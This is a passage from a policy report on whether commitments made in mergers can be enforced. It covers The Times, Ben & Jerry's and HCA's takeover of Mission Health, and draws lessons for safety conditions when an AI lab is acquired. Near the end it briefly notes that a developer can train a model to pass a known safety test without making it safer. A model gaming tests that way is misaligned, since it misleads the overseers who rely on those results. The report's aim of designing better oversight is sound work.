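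An agency that wanted a safety term could similarly argue that AI labs compete partly on safety, and that buying an unusually careful lab removes some of that competition. But Omnicom agreed to the FTC's terms, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed them. A buyer that expects a safety term to cost it billions would be more likely to contest it.

### Britain moves further than the EU

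Britain has changed its stated policy more clearly. In December 2024 the CMA let the mobile networks Vodafone and Three merge in return for promises to invest in their network, cap some prices and give smaller operators access on set terms. Terra and colleagues say this was the first behavioral remedy since 2020 that the CMA had accepted after an in-depth investigation. The CMA's revised guidance, published in December 2025, allows such remedies in a wider range of cases, including after a short first review. Practice has changed less so far. A&O Shearman reports that five of the CMA's six remedy cases in 2025 involved only divestitures.

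In its *Call for evidence*, the CMA said it was responding to feedback and wanted merger control to be faster, more predictable and more proportionate. It did not base its change of course on new research showing that behavioral remedies work. American officials have mostly talked about saving time and avoiding the risk of losing in court. These are legitimate reasons to settle, but they are not evidence that companies keep their promises more often than they did in 2017.

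The European Commission has hardly changed its approach to remedies. All nine of its remedy cases in 2025 required divestitures, and only one, the food-delivery merger of Prosus and Just Eat, added rules of conduct. The Commission is due to issue new merger guidelines by the end of 2026. The draft does not deal with remedies directly, though Terra and colleagues think its emphasis on innovation and investment could make behavioral commitments more common. A lab's founders currently have a better chance of getting a conduct condition from competition authorities in London and Washington than in Brussels, provided they can connect it to competition.

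### What carries over to an AI lab

The percentages do not carry over to safety commitments. Kwoka's method would count a conduct rule as a failure if prices rose for some unrelated reason, even if the company obeyed the rule perfectly. The drafter of a safety commitment often wants the conduct itself, such as giving outside testers 30 days with each model, and a buyer that does this has kept its promise regardless of prices.

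The case for divestiture does not apply well to AI labs either. Selling half of a lab to a competitor might preserve competition, but it would create a second owner that could build dangerous models.

The gap between formal compliance and real effect also exists for AI safety commitments, and it may be wider because safety tests go out of date quickly. An inspector who only checked that a lab had run the agreed tests would report full compliance, even if those tests were useless for the lab's newest model.

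The supermarket results apply to anything the buyer is allowed to choose. The buyer of an AI lab can pick inexperienced outside testers or ethics board members, just as a grocery chain can offer its worst stores to a weak rival. The European Commission could reject Google's candidates for trustee in the Fitbit case, and a regulator would need the same power over the choice of testers and board members.

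Kopke and colleagues found similar problems with monitoring trustees. In half of the 36 cases where they had enough information, the trustee did not do its job adequately. Some trustees lacked industry knowledge or struggled to get access to the business. Others had a conflict of interest because they were the merging companies' own deal advisers. In 60% of the divestitures with a trustee, the appointment came more than a month after the Commission's decision, and until then the companies could follow their own interpretation of their commitments. An AI lab could release a model in that time. The Fitbit commitments avoided this by requiring Google to appoint its trustee before closing.

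Serious problems also remained unsolved in nine of the 50 remedies that required separating a business from a larger one. Know-how and staff were among the hardest things to divide, and they make up most of an AI lab. A condition that the lab will be separated again if the buyer misbehaves is therefore credible only if the buyer has to keep the lab's people, code and computing accounts distinct from the start.

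These studies were possible because researchers can still look up prices, employment or market share years after a merger. No similar record of an AI lab's safety work exists unless someone creates it. A safety condition should therefore require the buyer to keep records of test results, release decisions and incidents in a form that an outsider could evaluate five years later.

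## The Times and Ben and Jerry's: independent boards inside acquired companies

A seller who doubts that a regulator will keep monitoring the buyer can try to secure oversight inside the acquired company, through a board that the buyer promises not to control. Google made DeepMind's founders a promise like this, but its terms are secret. The terms of two older takeovers are public. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times in 1981, independent directors were appointed to protect the editors from him. Unilever's purchase of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 gave an independent board responsibility for the company's social mission. Both arrangements lasted for decades, much longer than most merger conditions, but the owners found ways around them.

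### Murdoch's promises to the government

Murdoch already owned The Sun and the News of the World when he bid for The Times and The Sunday Times. Under the Fair Trading Act 1973, he needed the consent of the trade secretary, John Biffen, who normally had to get a report from the Monopolies and Mergers Commission first. The Act made an exception for newspapers that were not economic as going concerns, and Biffen used it. He approved the sale on January 27, 1981, with eight conditions, according to Canadian Competition Policy Record's *Times Newspapers Purchase Avoids Monopolies Probe*.

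Murdoch had to keep the two papers separate. He could not appoint or dismiss an editor unless a majority of the six independent directors agreed, and the existing independent directors had to approve any new ones. Editors would decide which political opinions their papers expressed, and journalists would take instructions only from their editors. Times Newspapers Holdings' *The Future of Times Newspapers* (1981) records that six days earlier Murdoch had made formal promises on these subjects to a committee that included the independent directors.

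According to Hansard (1981), the record of Parliament's debates, Biffen also had the conditions written into the companies' articles of association, their internal rules. An owner with all the shares can usually rewrite a company's articles, so the criminal law mattered more. Under the Act, breaching a condition was an offense punishable by up to two years in prison, a more severe penalty than either Live Nation or Google faced.

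### How Harold Evans left

In 1981 Murdoch made Harold Evans, who had edited The Sunday Times for 14 years, the editor of The Times. A year later he asked Evans to resign. Evans refused for about a week, then resigned. The independent directors could have blocked a dismissal, but Murdoch did not need their approval once Evans resigned.

An MP called this constructive dismissal, which means making someone's position so intolerable that he has to resign. Biffen replied that an editor who believed this was "under no obligation to resign" (Hansard 1982). He was right about the law, because if Evans had stayed, Murdoch would have needed a majority of the independent directors to dismiss him. But Evans would have had to produce a daily newspaper for an owner who wanted him gone, and he later complained that he could never get a fixed budget. Murdoch said Evans had lost the confidence of his senior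 staff. Evans's deputy, Charles Douglas-Home, replaced him.

The same MP told Biffen that this was the second breach. Murdoch had earlier transferred the newspapers' titles to another part of his group and then had to reverse it. If the transfer had stood, the independent directors would have kept all their powers at a company that no longer owned the names of its newspapers.

The government prosecuted nobody. The threat of prison may even have made enforcement less likely, because a prosecutor would have had to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt, and ministers had little wish to put a friendly newspaper owner on trial. Ministers also apparently had no regular way to check compliance. Hansard's *Times Newspapers Ltd* records Norman Tebbit, a later trade secretary, telling Parliament that "so far as I am aware" Murdoch's company had complied.

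The directors' power had some effect. When James Harding resigned as editor of The Times in December 2012, the directors withheld approval of John Witherow, the owner's choice to replace him, because they worried that the two papers would be merged. Witherow started work anyway as acting editor, and the directors confirmed him in September 2013.

### From relaxation to release

By 2019 Murdoch's British company, News UK, wanted the two papers to share journalists. The government agreed and replaced the 1981 conditions with new undertakings. In its *Notice of Acceptance* (2019), DCMS, the department responsible for the media, noted that the old governance terms "lacked clarity and certainty" about who was responsible for what.

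The new text was a sensible improvement, though it came 38 years after the sale. According to the UK government, it made the independent directors' decision "final and binding" in disputes between the editors and the company's other directors. The independent directors also had to report on compliance every year, and News UK had to supply information on request. In Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 23rd July 2019* (2019), the minister states that the undertakings created an explicit duty for the government and the CMA to monitor them.

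It lasted less than three years. In February 2021 News UK asked the government to release it from the undertakings altogether, citing the decline of print newspapers. The UK government's *Invitation to Comment* shows that the editors and the independent directors supported the request. They may have sincerely believed the rules were outdated, but the editors worked for Murdoch's company. A condition that relies on insiders to object is weak if they can come to share the owner's view.

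The media regulator Ofcom warned that releasing Murdoch from the undertakings would allow "greater proprietorial influence", but thought he had little incentive to interfere, because readers' trust was worth money to him. Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, ended them in February 2022. Within weeks, 17 directors of the papers' holding company had resigned, according to *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch’s legal undertakings end* (Tobitt, 2022).

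InPublishing reports that staff received an email assuring them that editorial independence was still "enshrined in the editors' contracts". That leaves each editor to enforce the contract against his own employer, and the editor and employer can agree to change it. Evans's experience suggests that an editor under pressure will settle.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

In April 2000, Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, a listed company that campaigned on peace, the environment and dairy farming. Co-founder Ben Cohen held stock worth about $39 million, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield held about $9.6 million (The Seattle Times, *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out*, 2000). *Freezing Out Ben & Jerry* (Page and Katz, 2012) argues that the law did not force the board to accept such a high offer, as many people believe it did, so the sellers had some room to bargain.

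They used it to get an unusually detailed merger agreement, which Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, later gave to a court in full. The subsidiary would keep its own board of 11 members:

- seven independent directors, drawn at first from the old board, who would choose their own successors
- two directors named by Meadowbrook Lane, an outside investment firm
- one director named by Unilever
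- the chief executive

Unilever, acting through its American subsidiary Conopco, had to elect the candidates each group chose. It could not remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Directors could serve any number of one-year terms. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," Unilever's lawyer Ronald Soiefer later said of the arrangement.

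The Ben and Jerry's board got "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. If a majority of directors reasonably thought the brand was at risk, the board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark.

Unilever had the remaining powers, including primary responsibility for finance and operations and the final decision on the annual business plan if the two sides could not agree. Although the board could veto the chief executive's decisions, Unilever could hire, pay and fire him, as long as it first consulted a small committee of the board in good faith.

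This worked fairly well for many years. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a filing for the board's side, the directors prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified crops. The company's charitable payments left little room for dispute because they followed a formula, which started at $1.1 million a year and rose with prices and sales. The foundation received over $68 million in 24 years, or about $2.8 million a year.

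### The sale in Israel

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Several American states pulled pension money out of Unilever. On June 29, 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business and its trademark rights to Avi Zinger, the local manufacturer, who would keep selling the ice cream in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's board sued six days later, arguing that the sale broke the merger agreement (Fortune (2022)).

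Unilever had a respectable defense, because deciding where to sell ice cream looks like an operational matter and Unilever controlled operations. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, Judge Lorna Schofield accepted that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott, as reported in The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. The board had a veto over trademark licensing, but it applied to "any action by the CEO". Unilever had made the Israeli sale itself, and it had held an international license to the brand since 2000. An AI lab's board could have the same problem if it can stop the lab's chief executive, but not the parent company, from releasing a model.

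The board asked for an injunction, a court order that would have held up the Israeli sale while the case continued. Judge Andrew Carter refused in August 2022, even though Unilever had accepted in the merger agreement that any breach would cause irreparable damage, which a court looks for before granting an injunction. He found the threatened harm to the brand too speculative, partly because Zinger's products would carry the name in Hebrew and Arabic rather than English. A claimant evidently still has to show irreparable damage even when the contract includes such a clause. The board also asked for the injunction after Unilever had signed the deal. A duty to give the board 60 days' notice before selling any rights would probably have helped it more than the clause.

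The two sides settled in December 2022, and the Israeli sale stood. In return, Unilever agreed to "respect and acknowledge" the board's responsibility for the mission and to seek its approval for decisions affecting the mission or the brand. It also agreed to pay $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to a company that supports Palestinian farmers.

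### The power to stop things and the power to speak

The dispute resumed about a year later, in December 2023, when the board and Ben and Jerry's managers proposed a statement calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. The board filed a new suit in November 2024. It alleges that Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if the ceasefire statement went out, then blocked three more statements on Gaza and a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Unilever denied censoring the company.

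The wording of the company's mission helps both sides. The articles of incorporation attached to the merger agreement call the mission "nonpartisan", which supports Unilever's position on the Trump post. They also commit the company to seeking "nonviolent ways to achieve peace", which supports the board's position on the ceasefire. A list of priorities from 2000 covers compostable tubs, milk from cows not treated with growth hormone, and shops run by charities. It doesn't mention wars abroad, but the agreement let the mission "evolve". Unilever also had good commercial reasons not to want one subsidiary taking positions that customers would attribute to the whole group, since it sells food and soap to people on every side of these disputes.

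The board's clearest power was to stop the chief executive from approving an advertisement. In this dispute it needed to make the company publish one, and the agreement had no equally clear clause for that. Safety boards are better placed because they would mostly want to stop or delay releases.

On March 3, 2025 Unilever told the Ben & Jerry's board that it intended to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, and gave the board four days to respond. The committee that Unilever was supposed to consult did not yet exist. The board's filing quotes Stever's performance review, which criticized him for having "repeatedly acquiesced" to the board. The filing also alleges that in February 2024 Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream division, told Stever to "fix your board" and threatened to remove the directors or fire him if they did not change. Unilever says that Stever resigned voluntarily,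 and no court has decided which account is right.

If the board's version is accurate, Unilever probably broke its promise to consult in good faith. But Unilever could have consulted the board properly and still replaced the chief executive. An episode like this will teach the company's managers that Unilever's approval matters more than the board's.

### Magnum changes the rules

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company on December 6, 2025, keeping a stake of just under 20%. According to Ben & Jerry's independent board, Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change how the brand was governed. Within days of the spin-off, Magnum adopted new rules for the board, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served.

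Mittal, a director since 2008, lost her seat immediately. The limit also forced out two other directors by the end of the year, and three more had to complete training, sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge" and accept the new rules by December 23 or face removal, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). By late January, six of the eight directors had left. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) describes the remaining two as linked to Magnum and Unilever. Greenfield had left the company in September 2025, saying it had lost its independence.

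Magnum says it did not remove any directors. It says they had become "ineligible" (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026)) and that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" (statement carried by VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*).

This position has some merit. Nine years is a normal benchmark, and Britain's corporate governance code treats longer service as a reason to doubt a director's independence. The merger agreement itself required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct. A board that chooses its own successors, without term limits, is accountable to almost no one, and an owner may fairly worry about what happens if it is badly run. Magnum says the Ben & Jerry's board was badly run. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports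 Magnum's accusation that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal is suing both companies for defamation, and alleges that Unilever threatened to publicize claims of financial misconduct unless she left.

Even so, the board has the stronger argument about the text. The agreement said the owner "shall not otherwise remove" a director, and it defined ineligibility by a director's conduct during the 2000 takeover, such as disparaging the deal. The ban on removal would not protect directors if the owner could add grounds for ineligibility whenever it liked. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of Ben and Jerry's social mission whom the independent directors had nominated. The board says ter Kulve, by then Magnum's chief executive, had called the appointment "excellent news" a few days earlier.

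Most of this dispute depended on who controlled the company's bylaws, which the agreement never clearly settled. One attachment let the board amend the bylaws. Another reserved amendments to Unilever and the board, and referred back to a section that gave Unilever everything not assigned to the board. Two sentences requiring the independent directors' consent to any change in the rules on eligibility, quorum and terms of office might have prevented the whole dispute.

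### Who had the right to sue

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of another. The dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Castel ruled that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf; he did not find that Unilever had respected the board's authority. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that the directors' powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively", and suing for Ben & Jerry's was not among them. Castel acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board. He also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant.

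This happened because the agreement named nobody to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand. Only Ben & Jerry's itself could enforce them, and Magnum now controls Ben & Jerry's. The agreement did let two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, jointly enforce the promises to employees, including a two-year limit on layoffs, and Unilever had to reimburse their reasonable legal fees. A director could also sue over his own removal. The drafters therefore knew how to give outsiders a right to sue, but they gave the temporary layoff limit stronger enforcement than the social mission, which the board was supposed to guard permanently.

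As its side had warned, this reading leaves the board's rights dependent on Unilever policing itself. The directors might still appeal, but a drafter should assume that courts will read such lists literally.

Three disputes survived. Two concern missed payments under the 2022 settlement of $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million to support Palestinian farmers. In the third, the directors are challenging the new eligibility rules. They can presumably do so because the agreement expressly allowed directors to defend their seats. As of early December 2026, there was no public ruling on whether the rules broke the agreement.

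Magnum has refilled the board. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that at the end of August the company announced three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech. The old independent directors did not choose them, and the new ones know what happened to their predecessors, though they may still turn out to be independent-minded. In July, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation said that its operations were at risk unless its funding resumed, while Magnum said that it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

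### Comparing the boards' powers

| Power | The Times | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Existing independent directors approved new ones | Independent directors chose their successors, until the owner changed the rules |
| Budget | Owner | Owner, apart from a formula for charitable payments |
| Information | No explicit duty to report to the government until 2019 | Mostly through a chief executive the owner could replace |
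| Veto | Hiring and dismissal of editors | Products, recipes, marketing and trademark use by the chief executive |
| Access to court | Only the government could prosecute | Directors could defend their seats, but could not enforce the mission |

The vetoes depended heavily on the other powers in the table. A veto is useful only if the board hears about a decision in time, and at both companies the people best placed to inform the board worked for the owner. Ben & Jerry's board alleges that a Unilever executive told Stever to limit the board's access to management. OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee, which can halt model releases, will similarly depend on what OpenAI's staff show it.

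Control over appointments delayed the owner longest. Unilever spent years arguing with directors it could not replace, and Magnum apparently decided that changing the board's membership was easier than persuading the directors. Losing the seats was much more serious because the former directors could not then sue over the mission.

Neither the Times board nor the Ben & Jerry's board controlled its business's budget, and Ben & Jerry's directors said in 2022 that Unilever had frozen their pay during the lawsuit. The formula for Unilever's charitable payments held until 2025, when the company withheld most of a payment while it audited the Ben & Jerry's foundation for the first time in 24 years. The foundation says that the audit found no wrongdoing and that it has never seen the report. Although the payment formula was precise, the terms for ending the payments were vague: Unilever could stop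 after ten years if the foundation's performance was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it.

### How an owner can work around a board

Both owners could reduce what their boards controlled without abolishing the boards. One way is to move what the board protects, as Murdoch briefly did with the newspapers' titles and Unilever did by selling Ben and Jerry's Israeli business. An AI company could likewise train its next model in a subsidiary that the acquired lab's safety board does not cover.

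An owner can also get around these protections by reaching the same result under a different name. Evans resigned, so the directors never voted on his dismissal. Witherow was only the acting editor. Magnum called Ben and Jerry's directors ineligible. A drafter cannot anticipate every label, but can write a clause that restricts the result itself. For example, the clause could say that no director's service may end before the term expires unless the other directors agree, whatever the reason or procedure.

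The less obvious ways of weakening a board are harder to guard against in a contract. According to the Ben & Jerry's filing, the owners restricted managers' communications with the board, altered its minutes and changed the quorum so that it could meet without any independent directors. No court has tested these allegations, and Magnum may have answers to them. Each of these changes looks like routine administration, so a director who sued over just one would seem petty. A board can therefore lose much of its authority before anything happens that is serious enough to sue over.

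## HCA and Mission Health: promises about the quality of care

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital company in the US, bought Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital system in western North Carolina, for $1.5 billion in 2019 and agreed to keep providing a list of services for ten years. The state's attorney general says that HCA broke this promise by letting emergency and cancer care deteriorate. HCA says that it promised to keep the services but not to maintain any particular standard. The dispute is over what the buyer promised, whereas Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever fought mostly over who had the power to decide.

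AI safety commitments can easily lead to the same argument. Residents feared that a commercial buyer would lower standards they could not measure. A patient can see that an emergency department is open, but not whether its nurses have too many patients. An AI lab's customers may know that it has a safety team without knowing whether the team had time to test the latest model.

### What the attorney general could negotiate

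In North Carolina, a charity has to notify the attorney general before it sells most of its property. Josh Stein, who held the office in 2018, reviewed the price HCA would pay for Mission Health and what would happen to the proceeds, which went to a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust. His office, the North Carolina Department of Justice, described his power to review such sales as "limited authority" in *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care*. He used the review to bargain over the sale, much as two other attorneys general later did with OpenAI.

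Stein won some precise terms for the system's five smaller hospitals, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General’s Office negotiations*. HCA had offered to keep their services for five years, and Stein got it to agree to ten. In the first draft, HCA promised "OB/GYN Services" at one of the hospitals without defining the term. The final version listed 12 requirements, including the ability to perform a cesarean within 30 minutes of deciding on one. HCA also had to build a psychiatric hospital with at least 120 beds in Asheville, and it opened the hospital in 2023.

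He did not change the equivalent clause for Mission Hospital, the system's large hospital in Asheville, perhaps because it already ran for ten years. North Carolina Department of Justice's *HCA fact sheet* (2023) nevertheless presents the promises on emergency and cancer care as part of what he had negotiated. North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) quotes the clause, under which HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" the services on an attached schedule. The schedule includes:

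- emergency and trauma services "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program", a standard for hospitals that treat serious injuries
- "Oncology Services", followed by a list of treatments such as surgery, radiation and chemotherapy

Stein also obtained the right to enforce these promises. If he thought Dogwood was failing to enforce them, he could sue in its name after notifying it and waiting 40 days. When he approved the sale in January 2019, he said this ensured that his office could take legal action if HCA failed to comply (North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Does Not Object to Mission/HCA Deal* (2019)).

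### What went wrong at the hospital

Stein sued in December 2023. In evidence his office gathered, two hospital employees testified that intensive care nurses commonly had three patients each, though the trauma standard allows no more than two. One of them said that emergency nurses used to have three patients each and now routinely had four, plus others in the hallways. In a new area where patients waited for care, one or two nurses might be responsible for 20 to 40 people.

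In cancer care, the main problem was that doctors left. In September 2023, the North Carolina Department of Justice (2023) wrote to HCA that Messino Cancer Group, which treated leukemia and lymphoma patients at the hospital, had decided it could no longer do the complex inpatient work safely. According to the complaint, as summarized in TechTarget's *NC Attorney General Sues HCA After Quality of Care Complaints*, the hospital employed five medical oncologists in 2021 and none by the time of the lawsuit. The hospital's own oncologists saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and ten in December 2023.

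The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, had also inspected the hospital and found its patients in "immediate jeopardy" because of incidents in 2022 and 2023. This is the agency's most serious finding, and means that a hospital has put patients at risk of serious harm or death. CMS concluded that the emergency department had failed to ensure it had enough nurses.

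HCA denies breaking the contract. It blames variations in staffing on the pandemic, and its chief nursing officer at the time testified that intensive care exceeded the permitted ratio less than four times a month. In a letter a month before the lawsuit, HCA's lawyers cited more than $12.4 million in capital investment in the cancer center since 2019, according to Healthcare Dive. But new equipment does little for patients if the hospital has no oncologist to supervise their treatment.

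### Does keeping a service mean keeping it good?

HCA's main defense is that the contract is "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required" (Jones, *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*). On this view, HCA would break its promise only by eliminating a service completely. To show that it had not discontinued treatment for complex blood cancers, HCA told the court that it had treated at least four patients with these cancers since 2023.

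The attorney general reads "shall not discontinue" as requiring HCA to maintain at least the level of service that existed before the sale. He also argues that HCA has in effect discontinued a service if it is so inadequate that patients will not or cannot use it. This resembles the claim that Murdoch in effect dismissed Harold Evans by making his job intolerable.

The negotiators anticipated this problem. In August 2018 Ronald Paulus, Mission Health's chief executive, emailed HCA that he had been trying to "keep services as they essentially are today", though he knew nobody could fully define them. He wanted the schedule to be a general description, but HCA wanted a literal list because it feared that vague duties could be reinterpreted later. Paulus conceded, which he called "incredibly painful", and added that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal."

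Stein's office also knew about the problem. During the review, one of his lawyers told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain current levels of service. She wrote that the contract did not say this, and that HCA said it would not have agreed to such a term. Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, replies that she was talking about all of the hospital's services, while he is suing only over those on the schedule.

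This history favors HCA, because Mission asked for broader protection and did not get it. A court should be slow to give a seller protection that it gave up in negotiations. Under HCA's reading, though, treating one cancer patient a year would apparently be enough to comply, which is a strange result. A strict version of the attorney general's reading has the opposite problem, since a small fall in patient numbers might be a breach. His narrower argument, that HCA discontinues a service when patients can no longer realistically use it, fits the wording better than either extreme.

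### What the judge decided

Judge Julianna Theall Earp ruled in April 2025 that the phrase "shall not discontinue" was ambiguous. After reviewing the emails and testimony, she decided on July 27, 2026, that the evidence still supported both readings and that the question needed a trial.

Earp did reject HCA's argument that a hospital provides a service by supplying the building, equipment and staff, and that doctors then decide whether to use them. She ruled that HCA had to make the services themselves available to patients, and added, "If HCA wanted a different result, it should have said so." For cancer care, this means HCA cannot simply say that the facilities were ready and no oncologist came.

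HCA won on ear, nose and throat surgery. The trauma standard requires a surgeon in this specialty to be promptly available, and HCA acknowledged that it may have had lapses in coverage. But the attorney general had identified no admissible evidence of a lapse in 2023, and Earp would not search the record for him. Even with a clear standard, he needed records of the breaches. He might have had those records if the contract had required HCA to log every hour without a surgeon on call.

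Earp retired days later, and Mark Davis took over the case. No trial date had been set at the time of the ruling (McDowell News, *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*). By October HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all, an argument a state senator called "grasping at straws" (North Carolina Health News, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority to enforce purchase* (2026)). HCA had already questioned whether Stein notified Dogwood properly before suing. A contract that let the attorney general sue in his own name, without notifying anyone first, would have avoided the dispute over notice.

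As of early December 2026, the public record showed no verdict or settlement. The ten-year promise expires in early 2029, so a trial and an appeal could use up most of the remaining time. After the promise expires, HCA must still provide the services, but only until the hospital lacks the qualified doctors or clinical staff to do so. HCA could then use the staff shortages at the center of the lawsuit as an excuse for ending a service.

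### A monitor that could report but not punish

Dogwood, rather than HCA, hired the independent monitor that checks compliance. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when the buyer pays the monitor. But Jones and Lewis report that Dogwood's senior management at the time came almost entirely from Mission's old board. These people had approved the sale, so they had some reason to hope it was going well.

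HCA's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the monitor had confirmed compliance every year since the sale. By then nurses and doctors were describing unsafe conditions. The first monitor, Gibbins Advisors, may have missed these problems or thought they did not breach the contract. If its job was to check whether the listed services still existed, it could truthfully report compliance while care got worse. The hospital's chief executive also signed a form each year stating that the services "were continuously offered".

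A second firm, Affiliated Monitors, has been more critical. In July 2026 it reported two areas of potential noncompliance during 2025, according to WFDD's *Judge allows NC attorney general’s lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026). One was the end of a rehabilitation service for injured workers and reduced access to some other services. The other was a new immediate-jeopardy finding by CMS.

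Some of the earlier findings of potential noncompliance are less informative than they seem. Carolina Public Press' *Mission Hospital plan of correction* explains that Dogwood does not want to give an opinion on matters before the court, so HCA will remain in "potential noncompliance" until the lawsuit ends.

Dogwood's lawyer said in the same article that the contract's only remedy is specific performance, meaning that HCA has to do what it promised. "There's no monetary penalties or anything like that," she said. This gives a buyer a good reason to delay. Suppose that employing fewer nurses saves $10 million a year, and after six years a court orders the hospital to hire them back. The buyer would still have saved $60 million, minus its legal costs.

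### What inspectors could do that the contract could not

CMS could act without working out what "discontinue" meant, because its rules apply to any hospital that treats Medicare patients, whoever owns it. Its inspectors can examine records and interview staff. A hospital that does not correct an immediate-jeopardy finding can lose its Medicare funding, which few large hospitals could survive. CMS accepted Mission Hospital's corrections and lifted every finding against it while the lawsuit was still waiting for trial.

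But those corrections did not last. CMS found immediate jeopardy at the hospital four times in five years, most recently in January 2026, according to Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson’s Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*. The threat to withdraw funding may be too drastic to be credible, since carrying it out would harm the patients CMS wants to protect. State health officials also had some leverage when the hospital asked to expand. In March 2026 they allowed it to add 95 beds, a decision two competitors have appealed.

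Federal rules set a minimum for every hospital, but Mission's board wanted the sale contract to preserve the better hospital it had built. The contract succeeded where its terms were easy to count, as with the 120 psychiatric beds, though HCA may have wanted to build those anyway. It also allowed the attorney general to bring a case he could not otherwise have brought. But nobody has yet shown that it improved emergency or cancer care.

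The attorney general's position under the contract is also weaker than a regulator's. Earp held that the attorney general's right to enforce the agreement came from the contract and was not a governmental power. HCA can therefore argue that his office's conduct in 2019 prevents him from relying on his current interpretation. She left that argument for trial because it was unclear whether anyone had told HCA about his lawyer's view.

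He has also relied on the federal inspectors' report, which is among his best evidence. No US agency inspects AI labs in this way. The seller of a lab would have to write inspections into the contract. Otherwise, the person enforcing it might have little to show a judge except testimony from unhappy employees.

### Promising a team or promising a test result

A clause such as "The buyer shall maintain a safety team" has the same weakness as HCA's promise. A buyer could cut the team from 60 people to three, give it a day to examine each model and still truthfully say that it had a safety team. A minimum headcount and budget would help, but these are also promises of an activity, and a large team can still do poor work or have its advice ignored.

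A promise of a result would instead bar the buyer from releasing a model until a named outside tester confirms that it has passed a stated test. If the buyer released the model without that confirmation, the breach would be clear without anyone having to decide what the negotiators meant by "maintain". The buyer would also have to meet this condition even if its safety staff resigned, just as Earp's ruling prevents HCA from relying on whichever doctors happen to be available to provide cancer care.

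The trauma clause in the Mission contract came closest to this. Because it referred to an outside standard, the judge could compare the hospital's staffing with a published ratio, which she could not do for cancer care. But the negotiators weakened the clause with the words "generally consistent". It will also take a trial to decide whether a hospital that misses the ratio 48 times a year satisfies it.

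The word "current" caused a smaller difficulty. Earp thought it probably referred to the 2014 edition of the trauma manual, which was in force at the time of the sale, although both sides had been citing the 2022 edition. The two editions hardly differ on the points in dispute. AI safety tests go out of date much faster, so an AI lab's sale contract should name someone who can update them and who does not work for the buyer.

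A clause that tests quality also has to say what happens if the buyer fails the test. For surgery at the smaller hospitals, Stein's office got HCA to accept the median quality at HCA's own comparable hospitals as the measure. But the clause uses this measure to judge whether HCA decides reasonably how much surgery to offer. If a hospital fell below the median, HCA might therefore have grounds to offer less surgery there, rather than a duty to improve it.

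Promises of results also have faults. A developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it much safer, and any fixed test will miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Looking for those dangers takes experienced people with time and access, so a seller should still ask for a safety team of a stated size. The test should decide whether the buyer can release the model. That rule is easier to enforce at an AI lab than at a hospital, because a lab can hold back a model that fails, while an emergency department that fails an inspection still has patients to treat.

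## T-Mobile, U.S. Steel and Nvidia: conditions where national security is at stake

North Carolina's attorney general could only bargain over the sale of Mission Health and then argue in court about what the contract meant. A government that reviews a purchase on national security grounds can usually forbid it, and can fine the buyer later without first winning a lawsuit. The US used these powers to fine T-Mobile after its merger with Sprint and to get a veto over decisions at U.S. Steel. China's conditions on Nvidia came from a competition regulator, but they became part of a security dispute between two governments.

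### T-Mobile's misdirected data

T-Mobile and Sprint were American mobile carriers with foreign owners, so the merger they agreed to in 2018 needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). T-Mobile signed a mitigation agreement that year and completed the $23 billion purchase in 2020.

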